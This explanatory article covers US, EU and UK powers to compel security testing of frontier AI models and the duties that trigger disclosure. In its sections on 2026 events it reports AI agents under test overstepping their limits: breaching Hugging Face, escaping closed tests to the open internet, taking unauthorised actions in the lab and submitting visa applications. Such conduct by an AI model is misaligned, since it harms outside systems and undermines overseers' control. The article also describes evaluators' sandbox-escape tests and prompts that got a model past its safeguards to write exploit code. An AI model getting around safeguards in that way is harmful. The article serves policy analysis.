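# Who Can Compel a Security Evaluation of a Frontier AI Model, and What Triggers a Duty to Disclose

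## What it means to compel an evaluation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that train these models, called developers, test them for dangerous abilities before release. Government institutes and private groups often run their own tests, usually because the developer has agreed to it. Two newer questions are whether anyone can require a test when the developer does not agree, and when a developer must tell a government or the public what it knows. The law on both differs from place to place, and as of early December 2026, many of the rules people discuss are in bills that no legislature has passed.

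A statute needs a more precise definition than "among the most capable," since the frontier moves every few months. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A broadly trained and adaptable model counts as a frontier model above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, instead defines a general-purpose model by its capabilities. Such a model shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. That period can matter a good deal because developers may already be using a model themselves, which lawyers call internal deployment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude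 Mythos Preview, the company opened an early version to its own staff on February 24, six weeks before it announced the model. Some legal duties apply to internal deployment, while others do not.

### One test from start to finish

A security evaluation tests what harm a model can do or help someone do (break into networks, build a weapon, escape its developer's control) and how well its safeguards and containment hold. These tests can require different versions of the model. A tester measuring what the model is capable of would want a version without safeguards, such as Anthropic's "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview. Testing what a member of the public could get from the model requires the safeguards to be on. To test containment, outside testers put an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and watched whether it could get out. It exploited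 known flaws and configuration mistakes very well, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

A fuller example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but has no statutory power to demand them. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview, and the institute published its results in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute gave the model access to a simulated corporate network it had built, called "The Last Ones", and explicitly told the model to attack. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It finished the attack in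 three of them, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

From the three-out-of-ten result, the AI Security Institute concluded fairly narrowly that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once somebody has given it access to the network. The simulation had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. However, its performance was still improving when the token budget ran out, so the result is a lower bound. The model failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test revealed little about its skill against industrial controls. A statute that attaches consequences to a test has to turn findings like these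 into a yes or a no.

Findings also go out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to the institute's post as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI cyber capability doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

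The institute had these figures only because Anthropic chose to hand over the model. In September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, reportedly without giving it to the institute first. That claim comes from the Financial Times, and TNW, which relayed it in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, had not verified it independently. Compelling an evaluation means taking that choice away from the developer, who would face a fine, a court order or exclusion from the market for refusing.

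### Five powers that people run together

A government may hold any of five powers over a developer. It may be able to demand information about a model, demand access and run its own tests, make the developer test the model or hire an auditor, withhold approval for its release, or order a halt. Public debate tends to call all of these "mandatory testing", which causes a lot of confusion because a law can grant one without the other four.

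The mildest power is the power to demand information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act gives this power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A provider (the EU's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) faces fines if it fails to respond or gives incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. But the answers are still the company's own account of its model.

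With a right of access, the official can check that account. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how far their access can go beyond an ordinary customer's. The Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and the infrastructure that hosts it, with up to the same access as the provider's own employees. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

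A government can instead require the developer to arrange testing by others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of this kind as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries. California's SB 53 comes close to requiring outside testing but does not. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, and the framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors. The state can penalise the developer for breaking these commitments, but the developer chooses the tests, so one that promised little outside testing would have to arrange little.

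An approval requirement makes a developer wait for permission before releasing a model, instead of letting the release proceed unless somebody intervenes. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on November 10, would work roughly this way. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

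An order to halt can apply to a model already in use. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The European Commission can already keep a model off the market as an interim measure in urgent cases, if it finds a prima facie infringement of the AI Act.

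Suppose a large developer publishes an assessment saying its new model would be of little use to hackers, and an official in Sacramento doubts it. California's Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. But SB 53 does not authorize the state to test the model, delay its release, or shut it down. An official in Brussels with the same doubt could demand the model and test it, but the developer would not have needed permission from Brussels to release it. Under the Kill Switch bill, federal officials could stop a model after an incident, but a bad result in a structured test would not count as one.

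Legislators draw these distinctions on purpose. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency, and a developer that couldn't would have complied by saying so. A California Assembly analysis called the provision "a disclosure requirement only" and contrasted it with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have obliged developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

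### The parts of a disclosure duty

The effect of a disclosure law depends on whom the duty covers, what event triggers it, who receives the disclosure, how soon it is due, and what happens if a covered party fails to disclose. SB 53, as the governor signed it in September 2025, contains several disclosure duties that differ on these points.

| Trigger | Who must disclose | Who receives it | How soon |
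|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | Before or at release |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
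| Critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

A "large" developer here is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

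What a developer must report depends on how the law defines the trigger. US frontier AI laws usually call the serious events that developers must report "critical safety incidents", but each law defines the term differently. In SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief had copied a dangerous model but not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. An alarming result in a planned test is not on SB 53's list of incidents either. Because the reporting deadlines run from discovery, a developer that monitors its models poorly may have less to report than one that monitors them well.

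Disclosure to a government also differs from disclosure to the public. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law. The public is to receive an anonymised annual summary instead, beginning in 2027.

The maximum civil penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking this fine. The act also helps the state learn of problems from employees. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks and who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General or federal authorities.

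### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) disclosed on April 7, 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. The company chose to do this, and by its own account even its internal safety policy did not require it. Another developer with a similar model might decide otherwise, as Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) pointed out on May 5. The article relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration, until then averse to regulating AI, was considering a review of new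 models before release. Executive Order 14409, which followed in June, kept such reviews voluntary.

Then, in the summer, developers disclosed that models under test had broken into outside systems. In July OpenAI reported that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during an internal evaluation. Anthropic later reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly closed tests, and in August UK AISI's testers caught agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions in the lab, as TNW reported. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of unauthorised access among the once hypothetical risks that have become "serious, documented concerns". These events strengthened the case for outside scrutiny. They also showed that an evaluation can itself do damage, sometimes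 with an unreleased model, which a duty triggered by release would not cover.

Governments and legislators are using or considering five approaches. The first is voluntary agreements, the basis of the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September. The second is to use powers the US government already has, such as the export restrictions it imposed in June to temporarily cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models. The third is disclosure laws, which California, New York and Illinois have turned to and some legislators want to back with independent auditors. The fourth is to give a regulator the right to access the models themselves, as the European Union has done. The fifth is government approval before release, which in the United States exists only in bills. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported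 on December 4 that Congress had no clear consensus on which of the competing ideas could become law.

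## The case for voluntary testing

The US government has chosen voluntary testing for frontier models. Officials who defend this choice argue that the government and the developer both want to know what a new model can do, and that they will find out sooner and in more detail by cooperating than through a legal demand.

Much of the Trump administration's argument is about China. "The risk of not being first is high," said Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the president's AI task force (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). He thinks falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries, while being first would leave the country better able to deal with it. On this view, delaying an American model to make it safer could still leave Americans less safe. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), who favour government review, concede in *AI Governance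 by Phone Call* that a developer who takes part in a review will release its model later than one who doesn't. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers recently released six models in three months. If every model had to pass a review at that rate, a queue could easily form.

One argument for voluntary testing is that cooperation can get testers more of what they need. Besides a version of the model without safeguards, they will probably want some help from the engineers who built it. A law can demand these things, but its drafters must specify them in advance, as the European Commission did when it listed source code, weights and logging in its July regulation. Two parties to an agreement can change what they share as the models change. Clayton wants the dialogue between government and industry to be "candid and comprehensive", according to MeriTalk's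 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It is plausible, though only a guess, that the risk of being fined over a tester's findings would give a company a reason to be less candid.

Developers also have secrets to protect. A model's weights are among the most valuable things its developer owns, and a description of how to defeat its safeguards would be useful to criminals. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that distrusts the government's security can negotiate better terms or refuse to share its model. However, this is a fairly weak argument against a mandatory law, because a statute could impose the same confidentiality duties on the testers, and the developer would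 lose only its ability to refuse.

### What developers give CAISI

The longest-running American voluntary testing scheme belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

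Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other government agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI can continue assessing a model after its release, and it also does research with the developers.

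CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Any developer could have declined, so this is the best evidence that voluntary access produces real tests. It is hard to say how much the tests achieved, because NIST did not name the models, publish the results alongside the figure, or separate pre-release tests from post-release ones. It credits the agreements with supporting "voluntary product improvements" but gives no example. The Congressional Research Service observes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier companies. The May agreements brought in some of those companies, but Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among those CAISI named.

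### Executive Order 14409, step by step

CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general. After Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do to software, the White House set up a second scheme that covers only cyberattacks. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave three agencies 60 days to build it: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The order requires only that NIST be consulted, and it does not mention CAISI by name.

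The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required the agencies first to develop a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations, and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Skill at designing a pathogen would not make a model covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn exactly what the threshold is, as with any classified threshold.

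The director of the NSA then decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. But the order relies on the developer to start this process. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. Officials would have little to test before release unless a developer brought them a model.

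If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe it as 30 days before release. For a model launched the way Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the government would get access before the limited release to partners in April, well ahead of any general release. By then, the developer's own staff could already have been using the model for weeks. The order sets no minimum period, so two days of access would be consistent with its text. Any access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider leaks.

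The government and the developer also jointly choose the trusted partners, who receive the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Operators of power grids or hospitals are the obvious candidates. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials with a say over early access can favor some companies over others, and that those left out may be less prepared when the model becomes widely available.

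Section 3(c) then rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause is important to the scheme's defenders, but it only prevents an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for making developers obtain a licence. It takes away no power that an agency already has under a statute, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. An executive order also cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law. A later president could revoke the whole order, as Trump did with Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office.

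Trump hesitated over even a voluntary review. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks passed on a fear held by some in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice, slow American developers down and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. The order he signed twelve days later was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), but the 90-day window that Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed was now 30 days.

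Sacks's worry has some basis, because a working voluntary programme would supply the staff, tests and habits that a mandatory one would need. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that it could become a template. But they argue that without the order, officials would still have gained access to the models through back channels, on terms they set case by case, an arrangement that Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, has called "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also expect that if a serious AI cyberattack came before the government had a settled procedure, a frightened White House would improvise something much harsher. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of Trump's movement had urged the president to go further than the order and make testing of advanced models mandatory.

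### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official described the framework as complete, with talks on the next steps under way. The administration invited companies to a meeting about it on August 4. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

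More than a month later, the document was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say who had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the document. Tim Harper of the center argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law in this area. The most informative public evidence came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive".

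The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid being covered, and an attacker could learn which techniques worry the NSA. But the order calls for a classified benchmark and does not require the framework around it to be secret. The government could publish how long reviews last, who has taken part and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether "voluntary testing" under the order means a month of hard probing or a short demonstration.

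### The White House accord and its deadlines

In the autumn the administration moved towards having the companies check themselves. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as an apparent turn away from the June order, under which government officials were supposed to examine the models.

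Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

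The accord improves on the June order by covering training as well as deployment. It therefore applies before release, which is when models under test broke into outside systems this summer. It is weaker in most other ways. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose both. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, with no duty to publish them or send them to an official. The signatories did allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now the accord is not legally binding, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

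Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Nothing the White House had released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The group also commissioned a report from the president's scientific advisers on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use science, and risks from models that their developers fail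 to control.

The task force's leaders were sterner about incidents than the White House had been about testing. They told AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the group, is to build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the accord. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning did not create a new legal duty.

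Clayton, who is in charge of the voluntary scheme, seems to doubt that goodwill will be enough. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk, Clayton cited the episode when he explained why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. His position is awkward for the voluntary case, although he is considering compulsion for incident reports rather than for tests.

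On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). SpaceX now appeared on the list in place of xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. These steps are modest, since a company could meet the December date before any audit takes place, and it would arguably keep its January promise if it tried to hold the board committee meeting but failed.

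A company that misses any of these dates will break no law. The accord created no regulatory requirements, and the commitments that CNA reports carry no penalty. Officials could complain in public, and the other signatories might too. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's reporter, who thought that the meeting "adds heft" to what the same article called a nonbinding accord. That seems partly right, since a company will find it harder to neglect a promise that has a date. But the dates don't give the government a right to inspect a model or the public a right to see an audit.

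### Voluntary testing in Britain

Like CAISI, UK AISI has no statutory right to see a model. Britain set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The British version shows that voluntary testing need not be secret. The institute published its Mythos Preview results and their limits, so readers can challenge its conclusions. They can't do that with a review under the American framework while its terms and results stay hidden. Altman said that working closely with bodies such as the British institute and its American counterpart would become more important as models improve.

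The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. The institute still depends on developers agreeing to have their models tested. A British statute would also be hard to enforce because the most important developers are American. Britain could mainly threaten to exclude them from its market, which a company might accept if the test looked burdensome enough. A voluntary arrangement can at least give the institute access to models whose developers have no obligation to Britain.

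### Whether a developer can refuse, narrow or ignore a test

Developers can refuse to take part in any of these schemes. Defenders can reply that no major US developer has refused, and that every leading company has joined at least one scheme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreements with CAISI, and Meta and Nvidia signed the accord. If the companies already take part voluntarily, a law to compel them would bring delay and litigation for little gain.

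The reply is weaker than it sounds because the companies have joined different arrangements. Microsoft agreed to government testing in May but isn't a signatory to the accord. Meta signed the accord, which doesn't give the government access to Meta's models. Meta may have shared models with federal testers in some other way, but its signature isn't evidence that it did. The claim of full participation can't be checked for the scheme under Executive Order 14409, because companies don't have to say whether they took part.

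Agreeing to one test also does not commit a developer to the next. Anthropic gave the British institute access to Mythos Preview but, according to the Financial Times, did not give it early access to the model's successor. There may have been a harmless reason, but the institute could not have insisted on access even if the reason had been a bad one.

A developer can also agree to testing on terms that leave out what matters most. The Congressional Research Service lists two possible gaps of this kind in the June order: the criteria for a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A company could submit a model for the cyber tests without showing outsiders anything about the model's biology capabilities. It could also wait to submit the model until its employees had used it for months. The order's access period need not cover internal evaluations,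 which is when the Hugging Face breach happened.

The developer also has no obligation to act on a result. Suppose a company gives the NSA its full 30 days, and on the last day the agency reports that the model can take over a hospital network. Under the order, the company could release the model the next morning without telling anyone. Defenders of voluntary testing would answer that no company would be so reckless, and they may be right about the present ones. Their best evidence would be a public list of which models the government had tested, what it had found and what each developer had changed, but the American framework keeps this information secret.

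The cooperation may also not be entirely voluntary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the June action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order. A developer asked for access now has to consider what the government might do if it refuses.

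## The case for using existing US federal powers

In July 2026, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whether the government had the authority to make the next frontier developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A month earlier, one of those tools had led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline worldwide.

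On this view, the executive can already compel a great deal without new legislation. Besides restricting exports, it can refuse to buy from a developer or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to keep the military supplied. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can investigate developers, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. But Congress did not design these tools for frontier models, and each provides only some of the five powers distinguished at the start.

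| Source of authority | Demand information | Get access and run tests | Make the developer test or hire an auditor | Withhold approval for release | Order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Yes, from a licence applicant | Perhaps, as a licence condition | Perhaps, as a licence condition | In effect, if foreigners will have access | In effect, with the same limit |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No clear power | No clear power |
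| Federal contracts | Yes, from a company that wants the contract | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | Only for government use | Only for government use |
| FTC | Yes | Unclear | By order or settlement, after an alleged violation | No | By order or settlement, after an alleged violation |
| Congressional committees | Yes | No | No | No | No |

### The letter that took two models offline

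Export rules usually work from a public list of items that need a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can bypass this list by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a named item. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that broader public restrictions often followed.

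Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted security partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which describes a copy that Bloomberg News saw. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it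 switched both models off for everyone.

Sources differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days. The export controls lasted 18 days, until Lutnick withdrew them on June 30, but the public went without Fable 5 for 19, until Anthropic restored access on July 1. Some users of Mythos 5 waited only about two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for that model.

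The evidence behind the order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks described this as the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides.

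Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released on the night of the order. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

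Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to the contrary. Officials may have acted reasonably on June 12, when a credible company had warned them about a model that had been public for three days. Keeping the restriction for another two and a half weeks is harder to justify, since checking whether an older model can do the same thing should take days at most.

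It is also unclear how much the government's own testing affected the decision. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI could have done the tests while others decided what to do. But if Transformer is right, the episode is poor evidence that officials use the existing powers to act on test results.

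The dispute ended in a negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. Lutnick then announced, in a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for AI models.

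### Whether export law covers access to a model

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fits the order well. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology, including "by informing a person that a license is required". As codified, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Kessler said the June letter had no interagency review and needed none.

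The other ground is a regulation that does allow BIS to act by individual notice. According to BIS, it requires an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries will get the item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5's capabilities gave this risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person. Commerce could answer that a user in a friendly country might pass access on to a hostile one, but that reasoning would apply to almost any product sold online.

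Export controls may not apply at all, because using a model over the internet may not be an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and industry has relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

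Commerce could reply that access to a model can eventually transfer some of its technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on a large number of its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review disputes this, because software can also be reverse-engineered from its compiled form, and the rules do not treat showing that form to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed for a cyberattack tool. That argument is more promising, but it would support a restriction on dangerous answers more easily than one on the whole model.

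The legal case for export control is much easier to make for weights, since giving them to a foreigner transfers the model itself. An order limited to weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including some of the people who were needed to repair the safeguards. It would also take effect before a model is released, when a government might want to intervene. Most of the debate concerns public access, but export control may have a stronger legal basis inside the company.

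A court could have clarified some of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls, which removed the immediate need for a ruling.

### Testing as the price of a licence

BIS can attach conditions to an export licence under its rule on the *Issuance of licenses*, and its *Standard License Condition FAQs* describe using them to protect national security. A licence that allows foreign access only after CAISI has tested the model seems a small extension of that practice. A developer that refused testing would lose its foreign customers, so this condition would come closer to compulsory testing than anything in the voluntary scheme.

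The June letter was poorly suited to this purpose because BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial. Commerce eventually got much of the same result by negotiating with Anthropic, which agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Beyond that agreement, Anthropic publicly promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help them.

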